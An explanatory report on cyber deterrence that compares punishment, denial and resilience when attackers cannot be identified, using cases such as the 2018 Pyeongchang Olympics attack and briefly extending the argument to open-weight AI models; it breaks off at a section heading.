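# Denial and resilience instead of punishment when attackers cannot be identified

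## What are punishment, denial and resilience?

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making the actor expect to lose more than they gain from it. Its most familiar form is punishment, a threat to penalize the culprit after the act, which works only if somebody can identify the culprit. Computer hackers often can't be identified, so strategists of cyber policy, and later of biosecurity and AI policy, have turned to denial and resilience. Denial discourages attackers by making an attack likely to fail or require a lot of resources to attempt. Resilience is the ability to keep working through an attack and recover quickly, so that a successful attack gains the attacker less.

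A useful example is the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February. It cut internet access and telecasts, grounded the broadcasters' drones and took down the Games' website. Spectators could not print their tickets, and an unusual number of seats stayed empty, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in *Cyberattack caused Olympic opening ceremony disruption* (2018). The organisers confirmed two days later that hackers had caused the trouble, but would not say whether they were Russian. According to the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018), anonymous American officials claimed later that month that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers and had used North Korean internet addresses to make the intrusion look like North Korea's work. Security experts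 still could not tell whether this access had led to the failures at the ceremony.

If South Korea had tried to prevent the attack by threatening punishment, it would have struggled to know whom to threaten. North Korea was the obvious suspect, but warning Pyongyang would not have deterred Russian officers who planned to plant false traces of North Korean involvement. A warning to "whoever does this" deters only an attacker who expects to be identified. To warn Russia specifically, Seoul would have had to guess the attacker correctly in advance, then support that guess when the evidence pointed in several directions.

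South Korea could also have announced, without knowing who might attack, that the Games had spare servers ready and that staff would hand out paper tickets at the gate. It is harder to know whether this would have deterred Russia.

### Snyder's distinction and Schelling's condition

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished punishment from denial in a 1959 Princeton research paper. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, then tried to bring deterring an attack and defending against one into a single framework. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* quotes a passage in which Snyder says that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. Snyder used "deterrence by punishment" to mean the threat of nuclear retaliation, and "deterrence by denial" to mean having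 forces that could block the enemy from taking territory.

Punishment and denial are both ways of influencing an attacker's decision, but they have opposite weaknesses. Yamashita, drawing on the 1959 paper, compares nuclear retaliation with a blocking army. Nuclear retaliation would do enormous harm, but the defender may well not carry it out, since the other side can retaliate in turn. A blocking army would do far less harm, but it will almost certainly fight if attacked, and the attacker can estimate its strength more easily because much of the information is public. Snyder conceded that nobody could draw an "absolutely sharp distinction" between the two functions. An army that halts an invasion, for example, also punishes the attacker by killing its soldiers.

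Forces used for denial, unlike those used for punishment, remain useful after deterrence has failed. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, give the example of India, which stationed troops in difficult mountain terrain on its border with China to make any Chinese advance a slow battle of attrition. By their account, China attacked anyway in September 1967, made no inroads and withdrew. The deployment failed to deter the attack but worked as a defence. Counting that outcome simply as a success for "denial" confuses the two results, and it is easy to make the same mistake about firewalls.

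Snyder wrote about territory, so his idea of denial must be broadened to cover computer networks or laboratories. Mallory's *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, written for the RAND Corporation, describes denial more generally as withholding the benefits the aggressor seeks. In practice, much of denial is hardening, which means making a particular target more difficult to attack successfully. Hardening one target can lead to displacement, in which attackers switch to a softer target or another method.

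The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "Deterrence is about intentions", and about influencing them as well as estimating them. Any form of deterrence has to meet this condition, which Solomon's *Cyberdeterrence between Nation-States* breaks into steps. The adversary has to receive the message, recognise it as a deterrent threat, interpret it as the sender meant it, and believe it. If any step fails, the adversary is not deterred, even if the defender has the weapons to carry out the threat.

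A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would also ruin the defender. Schelling's answer was for the defender to leave itself little choice. A government can station troops as a tripwire, so that an attack on an ally brings the two powers into direct contact and forces a response. Or it can make clear that the first shot would start a process neither side could control. Either way, the adversary has what Schelling called the last clear chance to avoid a collision. A government that bluffs and then backs down makes its later threats less believable, and Mallory notes that a reputation for following through is hard to repair.

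Solomon also points out that Schelling could take for granted that attackers would be identified. Satellites and radar can trace a ballistic missile to its launch point, and an armoured brigade that crosses a border is soon identified. Tripwires and commitments rely on everybody knowing who attacked.

### Why punishment came to stand for deterrence

For a long time, states rarely had to choose between deterring and defending, because the same weapons did both. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his book, Snyder dated the change to the long-range bomber and then to nuclear weapons. A bomber could destroy a city without first defeating the army in front of it.

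Solomon gives two reasons why denial then ceased to be a main strategy between the superpowers. Nuclear weapons could readily overwhelm passive defences, so a promise to make an attack fail was not believable. Neither side could be confident of destroying the other's arsenal in a first strike, so the victim could still retaliate. Deterrence therefore came to mean retaliation. Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence was not automatic just because both sides had nuclear weapons, and that building forces able to strike back after an attack would take sustained effort.

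Yamashita recounts that NATO's ground forces in Europe were much weaker than the Soviet Union's, so the alliance relied on the American nuclear threat to compensate. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, Europeans began to doubt that it would use its nuclear weapons to defend them. One answer to that doubt was denial through stronger conventional forces. But Zilincik and Sweijs find that strategists mostly thought about deterrence in terms of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck, and treated denial as secondary.

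The habit of equating deterrence with punishment outlasted the Cold War. In 1997 a National Academies committee on protecting the United States and its allies still described deterring an aggressor as "posing a credible threat of punishment". That definition is reasonable for missiles with known launch sites, but it fits badly when the Olympics are attacked and the attacker cannot be identified.

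### Where resilience belongs

Authors disagree on whether resilience is part of denial. Zilincik and Sweijs in effect include it. They define denial as any strategy that frustrates an adversary's military power, including cyber and terrorist attacks, and they classify these strategies by when and where they take effect. A defender can destroy the capability beforehand, stop it on the way, weaken it during the engagement, or reduce its effects at home after the attack. They call the last of these strategic effect reduction, and it would include the work of a well-drilled recovery team. Solomon also discusses resilience under denial. He reasons that a state that can show how well its systems would hold up under repeated penetration may persuade an attacker that the campaign is not worth starting.

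Other writers treat "deterrence by resilience" as a third kind, next to punishment and denial. The case for separating it from denial is that an attacker facing denial expects the attack to fail, while one facing resilience expects it to succeed, at least technically, but achieve little. A record of blocked intrusions supports the first expectation, and a record of fast repairs supports the second. Resilience also deters some attackers better than others. An hour's outage is of little use to someone who wants to cripple a power grid for a month, but it may satisfy someone who wants to humiliate the target on television for an evening.

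This report therefore uses "denial" and "resilience" as separate terms. Denial always refers to a form of deterrence. Resilience refers to a capacity that may or may not discourage attackers, and the report assumes neither without evidence.

### Limiting damage without deterring anyone

Damage limitation means reducing the harm an attack does, whether or not this discourages attackers. The repair work at Pyeongchang is an example. According to the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the malware could wipe data and disable whole networks, and the disruption might have been greater if administrators had not isolated it and replaced the affected computers. Recovery took several hours, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence research centre in Tallinn.

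In an earlier attack, in June 2017, the same GRU unit released the destructive malware NotPetya. Its victims included Heritage Valley, a hospital network in Pennsylvania. The U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) that the hospitals lost their most important clinical systems for about a week and their administrative systems for almost a month. The difference in downtime between the two attacks gives an idea of what a fast recovery can save, though it doesn't cleanly measure the value of good administrators because the attacks differed in design and scale.

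The recovery visibly avoided harm, but nothing in the record suggests that it discouraged the attackers. The British government attributes further operations to the same unit in the months that followed, then large-scale attacks on Georgian websites in October 2019. The GRU also went on to reconnoitre the officials, sponsors and logistics firms of the next Games, in Tokyo. If Pyeongchang's systems had stayed down for a week, the GRU might have done even more, or it might have done less because it had made its point, and one case cannot settle which.

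A more general reason to distinguish resilience from deterrence is that deterrence depends on what the attacker expects. A backup that nobody outside the organisation knows about cannot deter an attack, however well it works when needed, though it may still be well worth the money.

### Technical, legal and political attribution

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack or release with enough confidence to act. The confidence needed depends on the action, so a government may denounce a rival on evidence it would not accept as grounds for an air strike. Technical attribution traces machines, code and operators, legal attribution names people and proves their guilt to a court's standard, and political attribution is a government's decision to hold a state publicly responsible.

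The Olympic malware was close to a worst case for technical attribution. Within days, researchers at one company had noted similarities to NotPetya, and researchers at another had noted similarities to the tools of Chinese groups. Recorded Future, in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), found many leads but no conclusive answer, and suspected that somebody had mixed the clues on purpose. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, described the most striking clue in Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. Programs built with certain tools carry a hidden record of the development environment, which can help identify the author. The record in the Olympic wiper, the component that destroyed files, matched malware from Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean, and matched nothing else the firm had seen. Some of the researchers still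 had doubts, because North Korea had no evident motive and its leader's sister had attended the ceremony. They checked the record against the code by hand and found that the two did not fit, because somebody had forged the record.

Tracing the infrastructure did not help much either. The researchers traced a control server in Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria and a buyer with a Norwegian address, which belonged to a commercial service for hiding addresses. A linked email account led to a small network in Kazakhstan, but they could trace it no further. In March 2018 Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called accurate attribution an open question.

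Yet the American officials who spoke anonymously in February had already named the GRU. Governments have spies and intercepts as well as forensic laboratories, and Solomon expects that in many cases technical data will become conclusive only when analysts combine them with such sources. So technical attribution can fail, at least in public, even when a government knows enough for political attribution.

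Political attribution can fail even when everything else is in place. A government may know who was responsible but prefer to keep quiet for diplomatic reasons or to protect its sources. Britain did not publicly blame the GRU for the Pyeongchang attack until 19 October 2020, two years and eight months after the ceremony. It then said the GRU unit was almost certainly responsible, which on the British scale means a probability of at least 95 per cent. Proxies can also prevent attribution. Mallory describes how states act through groups they can disown, so investigators might trace the hackers and a court might convict them without proving their link to a government.

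Legal attribution can stall when the accused are out of the courts' reach. On the day of the British statement, American prosecutors announced charges against six GRU officers, all nationals and residents of Russia. The Department of Justice added the customary reminder that an indictment is an accusation and that the defendants are presumed innocent. A court is unlikely to test the evidence unless the officers travel somewhere that will hand them over. Moscow has repeatedly denied the allegations, as The Business Standard noted in *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

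John Demers, the American assistant attorney general who announced the charges, said that the attempt to pin the attack on North Korea had failed. It did fail to disguise the source permanently, since researchers eventually traced the malware to the GRU unit. But a false flag may not need to last to be useful, and this one confused the public evidence during the weeks when a response would have been most forceful. A threat of punishment that takes effect years later, against officers who can stay at home, is weaker than the one Schelling had in mind.

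### Attackers who use somebody else's model

The same difficulty can arise with artificial intelligence, especially with models that their developers no longer control. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or see how they are used.

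An untraceable release is the publication of a dangerous model, or its use in an attack, by someone nobody can identify with enough confidence to punish. Gatekeepers can still be identified. These are firms whose services attackers must use, such as websites that host models, cloud providers that rent out computing power, and companies that make DNA to order.

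## Why does an unknown culprit weaken punishment but not denial?

The argument for denial is easier to examine as a small calculation. Suppose an attacker goes ahead only if:

p·g − k − q·s > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, g is what the attacker gains if it does, and k is what the attacker gives up by trying, whether or not the attack succeeds. q is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and s is the severity of the punishment, on the same scale as g. All five are the attacker's own estimates.

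Punishment works through q·s. If the attacker is confident of staying anonymous, q is zero, so q·s is zero however large s is. Hardening makes p smaller or k larger, and resilience makes g smaller. None of these effects depends on identifying the attacker. A strong lock is just as hard to pick when nobody knows who the burglar is, and a backup restores deleted files no matter who deleted them.

### A worked example

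In a hypothetical attack, the attacker has an even chance of success (p = 0.5), would gain 100 by succeeding, and spends 5 on the attempt. The expected gain is 50, or 45 after subtracting the cost of the attempt. If the punishment is 200, a defender that relies on punishment alone has to persuade the attacker that the chance of being caught and punished (q) is above 45/200, or 22.5%.

If q is zero, deterrence depends entirely on hardening. The expected gain of 100 times p has to fall below the cost of 5, so p must be below 5%, which is hard to achieve against a skilled attacker. But suppose the defender is moderately good at both hardening and recovery, so that p is 0.2 and g is 50. The attacker now expects to gain 10 and spend 5, and any q above 2.5% is enough to deter the attack.

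| Defender's measures | p | g | Attacker's net gain before punishment | q needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 100 | 45 | above 22.5% |
| Hardening only | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | above 7.5% |
| Resilience only | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | above 10% |
| Hardening and resilience | 0.2 | 50 | 5 | above 2.5% |

Denial and punishment are substitutes because more of one reduces the need for the other. They are also complements because, with denial in place, punishment can deter with less reliable attribution. Suppose the victim has a 5% chance of catching and punishing the attacker, which makes the expected punishment 10. That is far too little to offset a gain of 45. But hardening and resilience together reduce the gain to 5, half the expected punishment, so a state still has good reason to identify attackers even if it can only do so occasionally.

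Denial on its own is weakest against cheap attacks. With q at zero, hardening deters only if p falls below k divided by g. If an attempt costs 0.1 instead of 5, as it might for someone sending fraudulent emails in bulk, p has to fall below 0.1%. An anonymous attacker can also keep trying, since each failure costs only k. The American political scientist Joseph Nye noted in 2017 that the Pentagon was reporting more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, so failure evidently does not deter everyone. Hardening mostly limits the damage from attempts like these.

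### Does denial need any attribution?

*Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (Lonergan, 2021) concludes that ideas from nuclear deterrence and punishment fit cyberspace badly, and that denial is the better approach. To punishment and denial, Nye added entanglement and norms. Entanglement means that a successful attack would also hurt the attacker, as it would hurt China to cripple the American economy it trades with. It does little to deter North Korea, which trades with hardly anyone. Norms work by damaging the reputation of a state that breaks them, so, like punishment, they require knowing who the attacker was. Nye called denial "indifferent to attribution", and he thought the same was true of entanglement.

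He is right about the moment of the attack. But well before then, a defender has to make some decisions that depend on knowing something about the adversary.

One of these decisions is what to defend. No organisation can harden everything, and g is the attacker's gain, so the defender has to guess what the attacker wants. The organisers in Pyeongchang would have prepared differently for a thief after spectators' card numbers than for somebody who wanted to embarrass them on television. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, observe that knowing an adversary's motives and behaviour makes it easier to limit future breaches. After a failed intrusion, it also helps to work out what the intruder will do differently next time. But the defender can do all this without identifying the attacker. A bank can prepare for criminals who want money without knowing who they are, and knowledge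 of what attackers want is much easier to get than proof against a particular gang.

Denial outside the defender's own network requires knowing more about the attacker. Zilincik and Sweijs count eliminating an adversary's capability as a form of denial, which requires finding that capability first. A government that wants to disable the servers behind an attack must know which machines to target and, ideally, who owns them. In the Olympic case, one of the control servers was in Argentina, which had nothing to do with the attack. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* also warns that entering an adversary's network to disrupt attacks risks escalation, and this risk is hard to judge without knowing who the adversary is.

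Publishing an attacker's methods is a gentler way to interfere, and it can work even when the culprit is unknown. Rid and Buchanan report that after Kaspersky exposed a spying operation called Careto, its operators dismantled it within an hour. Two other operations, MiniDuke and Icefog, also disappeared after Kaspersky exposed them, even though it had not named a suspect or even a suspected country.

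Naming the culprit did not clearly work better. When the American company Mandiant publicly blamed a Chinese army unit for a long spying campaign in February 2013, the activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after the report. The operators of another campaign, NetTraveler, moved their servers to Hong Kong and carried on. The comparison is rough because the operations differed in many ways besides whether anyone had named the operators. It is also hard to tell whether the operators who vanished gave up or came back with new tools.

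### How poor is attribution?

The case for denial also assumes that attribution is too unreliable for punishment to work. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution gradually reduces uncertainty rather than simply succeeding or failing. Investigators can often work out from forensic evidence how an intruder got in, but determining who was responsible, and why, takes more judgement. The quality of the answer depends on the investigators' skill, money and time, and on how careful the attacker was.

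Even careful attackers make mistakes, and Rid and Buchanan point out that a single one can give investigators the clue they need. Attribution thus reverses the common saying in computer security that the defender has to get it right every time and the attacker only once. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, agrees that states have become better at attribution. He calls the process tedious but says that investigators have attributed a lot of the significant cyber activity, contrary to conventional wisdom.

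The effort put into attribution depends on the damage. Rid and Buchanan argue that a government will spend more on finding the culprit after a severe attack, while a company that sees no obvious harm may not investigate at all. This complicates the formula, which treats q as independent of the other terms. A defender that recovers within an hour has less reason to spend months tracing the intruder, so resilience can lower q as well as g. Hardening may raise q. If it makes intrusion difficult enough to drive away minor intruders, investigators have fewer cases and can concentrate on the serious ones.

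Whether attribution is good enough also depends on who needs convincing. Among the three audiences Nye identified, the defending government wants to be fairly sure before it acts, so that a third party can't trick it into a conflict. The public, at home and abroad, may want to see evidence that the government would rather keep secret. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, American officials at first avoided explaining fully how they knew, and many technical experts did not believe them. The scepticism eased only after a leak exposed a valuable source by suggesting that the United States had access to North Korean networks.

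Nye's remaining audience is the attacker, who knows who did it but not how good the victim's investigators are. This audience matters most for deterrence because q is the attacker's guess. A government can deter an attacker with evidence too weak for a court if the attacker believes the government would act on it.

Governments therefore have a reason to advertise what they can do. In a 2012 speech Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them and hold them accountable. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) used game theory to study related claims in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*. In their model the defender signals its capacity to retaliate, but the attacker can't verify the signals and the defender can't be certain who attacked. In some equilibria (combinations of strategies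 that neither side wants to depart from), the signals deter the attacker. In another, the defender benefits by using them to lure the attacker into attacking more. A shrewd attacker may therefore not take talk of retaliation as an attempt to prevent an attack.

Identifying a culprit doesn't guarantee punishment either. If a victim identifies 60% of its attackers but punishes only a tenth of those, q is 6%. *Deterring Cyber Coercion* (Blagden, 2020) lists several attacks that the United States failed to deter, including those on its financial system and the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, on the Sands Casino in 2013 and on Sony. Better forensics would not have helped, because investigators did identify the culprits, Iran and North Korea, both much weaker than the United States.

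Blagden does not conclude that punishment fails in general. He considers the Sony attack rudimentary and not very damaging, and expects victims to be more determined to hit back after a worse one. He also notes that attacks which governments considered but abandoned for fear of retaliation leave no record, so a list of known attacks makes deterrence look less effective than it is. This is a fair point, but without a record, nobody can count those abandoned attacks as evidence that punishment works.

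### Retaliating when there are several suspects

The formula has only one attacker. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several, and this reveals problems that don't appear with a single q. In each round, at most one attacker has an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees a clue, which may be misleading, and estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty. It retaliates against a suspect if the benefit outweighs the risk of hitting an innocent party.

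The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It may see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the activity was a simulation by hackers working for the party in Michigan. It may miss a real attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and incompetence for the damage Stuxnet malware was doing to its nuclear centrifuges. Or it may blame the wrong party. In 1998 American investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, although the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

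False alarms make punishment a weaker deterrent because a potential attacker may be punished even if it does nothing. In the invented example, a 22.5% chance of punishment is enough to deter the attacker when there are no false alarms. But if it faces a 30% chance of punishment when it attacks and a 10% chance when it doesn't, attacking adds only 20 percentage points to its risk. That is not enough to deter it, so it attacks.

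Aggression by one suspect also encourages the others. If North Korea becomes more aggressive, it becomes the likelier culprit in any unexplained attack. Every other suspect then looks less guilty and faces less retaliation, so it attacks more. Baliga and colleagues cite Pyeongchang as an example, since North Korea's record made it a good country for the GRU to hide behind. They criticise the American defence department's 2018 strategy for focusing on Russia and China. If the United States neglects the smaller attackers, they become more aggressive and make it easier for the large ones to avoid blame.

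The same mechanism gives denial an extra benefit. If hardening makes attacks less rewarding for one group of attackers, that group attacks less and provides less cover for the others. Suspicion then falls more heavily on those who remain. This can raise q even for attackers that hardening doesn't stop, which gives them more reason to hold back.

Better attribution can weaken deterrence. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. When they find it in an attack, they can be certain that North Korea was responsible. But when an attack seems to come from a North Korean server and the snippet is missing, they have a new reason to doubt North Korea's responsibility. In a numerical example from Baliga and colleagues, the snippet turns up in only a quarter of attacks. The United States always retaliates when it finds the snippet. After the more ambiguous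 signals, it retaliates only a third of the time, compared with two-thirds before the discovery. In response, North Korea's probability of attacking rises from a quarter to a third.

Detecting more attacks can similarly weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Reducing false alarms, however, always strengthens deterrence in the model.

Baliga and colleagues advise governments to commit in advance to a doctrine for retaliation. When the evidence is clear, a government should retaliate more aggressively than it would otherwise want to, because one that decides only after an attack can no longer deter it and will tend to do too little. When the evidence is particularly ambiguous, the best doctrine may be to retaliate less. A doctrine that works reduces the number of attacks, so a doubtful signal is more likely to be a false alarm. They would also aim threats at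 the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* uses an imaginary crisis to show how punishing the wrong country could escalate. Hackers steal the plans for a fighter jet from an American contractor. The United States blames China and paralyses Chinese military networks for a week, but the thieves were Iranians who had used a Chinese server and North Korean coding techniques. China thinks the accusation is a pretext and attacks the electricity grid around Washington during a heat wave. Several people die, and the president orders a missile strike that kills two dozen Chinese programmers.

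Harsher punishment can also compensate for a low q, since the formula multiplies the two, but it can't compensate for a q of zero. In Baliga and colleagues' model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it because a defender who is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use the milder weapon. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out some objections, such as the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

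Holding back when the evidence is unclear also gives attackers a reason to obscure it. Baliga and colleagues accept that full deterrence is not feasible in cyberspace. Their doctrine leaves the most careful attackers with little to fear, so defenders have to use hardening and resilience against them. These attackers are often also the best at breaking in. Nye expected that at least some intrusions by a major power's military or intelligence agencies would get past most defences. In the formula, q tends to be lowest for the attackers whose p is highest, and against them the defender has to rely heavily on recovery.

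### Retaliating against shared interests

Blagden proposes a way to punish an attacker without working out which suspect is responsible. He argues that an attacker who wants to coerce its victim has to reveal what it wants, which shows the victim what it values. The victim can then threaten those interests even if several states share them. For example, if an unidentified NATO member attacked Russia, Russia could retaliate against something that all NATO members value.

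He thinks Iran may have done something like this after Stuxnet. It could narrow the suspects to Israel, the United States and perhaps one of their allies. It then appears to have struck at all of them, using Hezbollah and Hamas against Israel, and cyberattacks against American finance and Saudi Aramco.

The obvious objection is that this punishes the innocent. Blagden acknowledges it and cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's warning that punishing many for the crimes of a few can be unpopular and illegitimate, and can embolden opponents. Blagden replies that a powerful state with enough at stake may decide that the benefits outweigh these harms. He also suggests that innocent suspects could clear themselves by publicly renouncing whatever the attack had gained them. That might work for captured territory, but it is hard to see how Saudi Arabia could have given back a delay to Iran's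 nuclear programme.

The proposal also weakens a state's incentive for restraint. If a state expects to suffer for whatever its allies do, and thinks one of them will probably attack anyway, it gains little by holding back. The proposal is vulnerable to false flags too. Blagden imagines Russia staging an attack on American forces in Asia that seems to benefit China, in the hope that the United States and China will fight each other. He thinks diplomacy could often expose such a trick, as long as neither side feels it must strike first.

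The proposal cannot work against attackers who want nothing from the victim. Blagden excludes people who hack for fun, because they have no political cause to threaten. This sort of retaliation would also fail against someone who anonymously released a dangerous AI model for the thrill of it. Blagden takes some comfort in thinking that such people are less likely than states to have the means for a mass-casualty attack, but an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities would weaken that assumption.

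Blagden expects denial to remain the better first choice even against political attackers. Retaliation against shared interests is likely to hurt civilians, so an attacker may doubt that the victim would carry it out. Hardening a computer network hurts nobody, and the defender can do it before it has a suspect.

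## How did cyber strategy turn to denial, and did it work?

The American military came to prefer denial to retaliation about a decade before Blagden wrote, and for similar reasons. Martin Libicki set out the doubts about retaliation in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), a RAND study for the US Air Force done while the Pentagon was setting up Cyber Command.

### From retaliation to denial

Libicki began with the 2007 attack on Estonia. That April, the Estonian government moved a Russian war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and thousands of hijacked computers flooded government and bank websites with traffic. Some of the traffic led back to the Kremlin, but Russia denied responsibility and did not welcome investigators. The only person convicted by the time Libicki wrote was an Estonian of Russian descent. Libicki thought that Estonia could easily have retaliated against the wrong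 party, and that a declared policy of deterrence probably would not have prevented the attack. Estonia shut out foreign traffic so that people inside the country could still use the sites, and paid for extra internet connections. The attacks stopped after a few weeks, but Libicki could not tell whether these measures contributed.

Libicki had other worries about retaliation besides attribution. A cyberattack exploits a flaw that the victim can repair once the attack has exposed it, so a government that retaliates successfully may be unable to do it again. Nuclear weapons don't have this limit, since the thousandth bomb can do as much damage as the first. Nor can a government disarm the attacker, because computers are cheap and hackers can work from anywhere. Threatening retaliation could also weaken security at home. If the government treats cyberattacks as acts of war, the companies that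 own critical infrastructure may escape liability for the consequences and so have less reason to invest in protection.

When an attack has obvious effects but no obvious source, a government that has promised to retaliate must either risk hitting the wrong country or do nothing and weaken its other threats.

Libicki advised the Air Force to treat defence as its most important activity in cyberspace, mainly because the armed forces had to keep working during an attack. After a serious attack, he advised, commanders should first find out whether a physical attack is about to follow, then hide the extent of the damage, then recover, and only then think about retaliation. He argued for limiting damage and did not promise that good defences would deter attackers. *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (Soesanto, 2022) quotes a later book in which he warned that such claims "need to be viewed cautiously".

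William Lynn, then the American deputy defence secretary, was more hopeful. In *Defending a New Domain* (2010), he revealed that a foreign intelligence agency's code had entered classified networks in 2008 through an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. He called it the most significant breach of American military computers ever.

Lynn pointed out that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally doesn't come with a return address. Forensic work to identify an attacker could take months, if it succeeded at all, and a terrorist group might have no assets to retaliate against. Many intrusions were closer to spying than to war. Attackers also often worked through hijacked servers in neutral countries, so retaliating could have unintended consequences. He concluded that deterrence would have to rely more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliation.

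The same article gives good reason to doubt that conclusion. Lynn believed that attackers had the upper hand, that defences would always lag behind them, and that a "fortress mentality" would fail. In the earlier formula, this means p (the attacker's chance of success) stays high, so denial has to work mainly by reducing what the attacker gains.

Lynn's solution was to make the defences faster. The Pentagon would keep its security software up to date and use sensors to detect intrusions, while the National Security Agency's systems would use intelligence warnings to block malicious code automatically. Staff would hunt for intruders who got through, and troops would train to operate with damaged networks. These measures could limit harm, but he gave no evidence that they had persuaded anyone to stop attacking.

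The Pentagon's 2011 cyber strategy adopted much of this programme, including the active defences. Its April 2015 strategy gave retaliation a larger role and proposed to deter attackers by combining it with denial and resilience. That same month, President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers. Soesanto counts close to 200 people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that the Treasury had since sanctioned under this and related programmes. He sees no drop in any of the four countries' cyber activity against the United States.

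### Fischerkeller and Harknett's case against deterrence

Richard Harknett and Emily Goldman argued in 2016 that strategists had misunderstood cyber conflict. In their view, defenders could win individual encounters, but attackers would keep coming, and defence alone could achieve a draw at best. A year later, Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller concluded that deterrence was not a credible strategy for cyberspace.

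A deterrent threat succeeds when the other side does nothing. That is a sensible aim with nuclear weapons, since a single use would be catastrophic and decades can pass without one. But computer networks are always connected and attacking them takes few resources, so states spy, steal and disrupt every day, mostly far below the level of an armed attack. *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019) summarises the argument that deterrence has already failed below that level. A defender that waits for its threats to work leaves the initiative to the attacker.

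Fischerkeller and Harknett wanted the United States to stay in constant contact with its adversaries in cyberspace and use cyber operations against them rather than threaten to, a strategy that became known as persistent engagement. They thought it could lead to an "agreed competition", in which states compete hard in cyberspace but tacitly stop short of armed conflict. They considered sanctions, indictments and public accusations weak punishments that governments use when they can't credibly impose strong ones.

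Their argument is compatible with deterring the worst attacks. In a report that Uribe and colleagues quote, the Trump administration made the same distinction, saying that the United States was still in a strong position to deter cyberattacks amounting to a use of force but faced "significant challenges" in deterring the growing number below that threshold.

In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, and the Pentagon began to "defend forward", which means disrupting attackers before they reach American networks. Before that year's midterm elections, Cyber Command sent messages directly to Russian operatives and temporarily disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran online influence campaigns. In 2020 it tampered with the control servers of Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that it feared could disrupt the presidential election.

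According to Soesanto, both targets recovered. He also observes that Cyber Command timed its known operations to halt particular campaigns, whereas the theory calls for continuous pressure. So the public record suggests that a single strike's effects wear off, but it can't show whether continuous pressure would work better.

Exposing an attacker's tools had mixed results too. Careto's operators dismantled their operation within an hour of exposure, but Oilrig, an Iranian group, survived a much worse leak. In 2019 somebody, perhaps the CIA, published its tools, source code and list of victims. Soesanto supposes that this made the team's life hellish for a while, but it kept using some of its old tools and developed many new ones. By May 2020 it had become the first group known to use a new technique for encrypting its malware's address lookups.

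### Denial by disrupting the attacker

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to devise a national strategy, proposed "layered cyber deterrence". The United States would promote norms of good behaviour, deny attackers benefits by making its networks more secure and resilient, and impose costs on those who attacked anyway. The commission also endorsed defending forward. Soesanto finds this contradictory, because persistent engagement came from people who thought deterrence was the wrong strategy. A government could do both, by disrupting a campaign to stop it and hoping that repeated disruptions will discourage others. It would still need evidence that the disruptions had discouraged anyone.

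Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who both served on the commission, developed a version of this idea in *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (2021). As Soesanto explains it, they distinguish defence, which protects one's own networks, from denial, which prevents the adversary from succeeding on the battlefield. In conventional war, an air force might do this by bombing an invading army's fuel depots; the equivalent in cyberspace is disrupting the hackers' tools and servers and the organisations behind them. Borghard and Lonergan consider defending forward the closest existing practice.

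This approach is attractive because it can raise k, the cost of trying. A group that has to rent new servers and rewrite its malware before every campaign faces a higher k than one that merely runs into a firewall.

But a defender working outside its own network has to know which machines to target, understand the attackers' tools well enough to interfere with them, and act before the attack is over. It doesn't necessarily have to know who is giving the orders. To disable a network like Trickbot, a defender needs to know how its control servers work, but can leave prosecutors to find out who runs it. An attacker who has never struck before and uses freshly rented machines is much harder to disrupt in advance.

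Borghard and Lonergan's version of denial therefore relies more on attribution, but has a better chance of hurting the attacker's operation. It also creates ambiguity, because a state that finds American hackers in its networks can't easily tell whether they are there to stop an attack or to prepare one.

### The Stimson Center's critique

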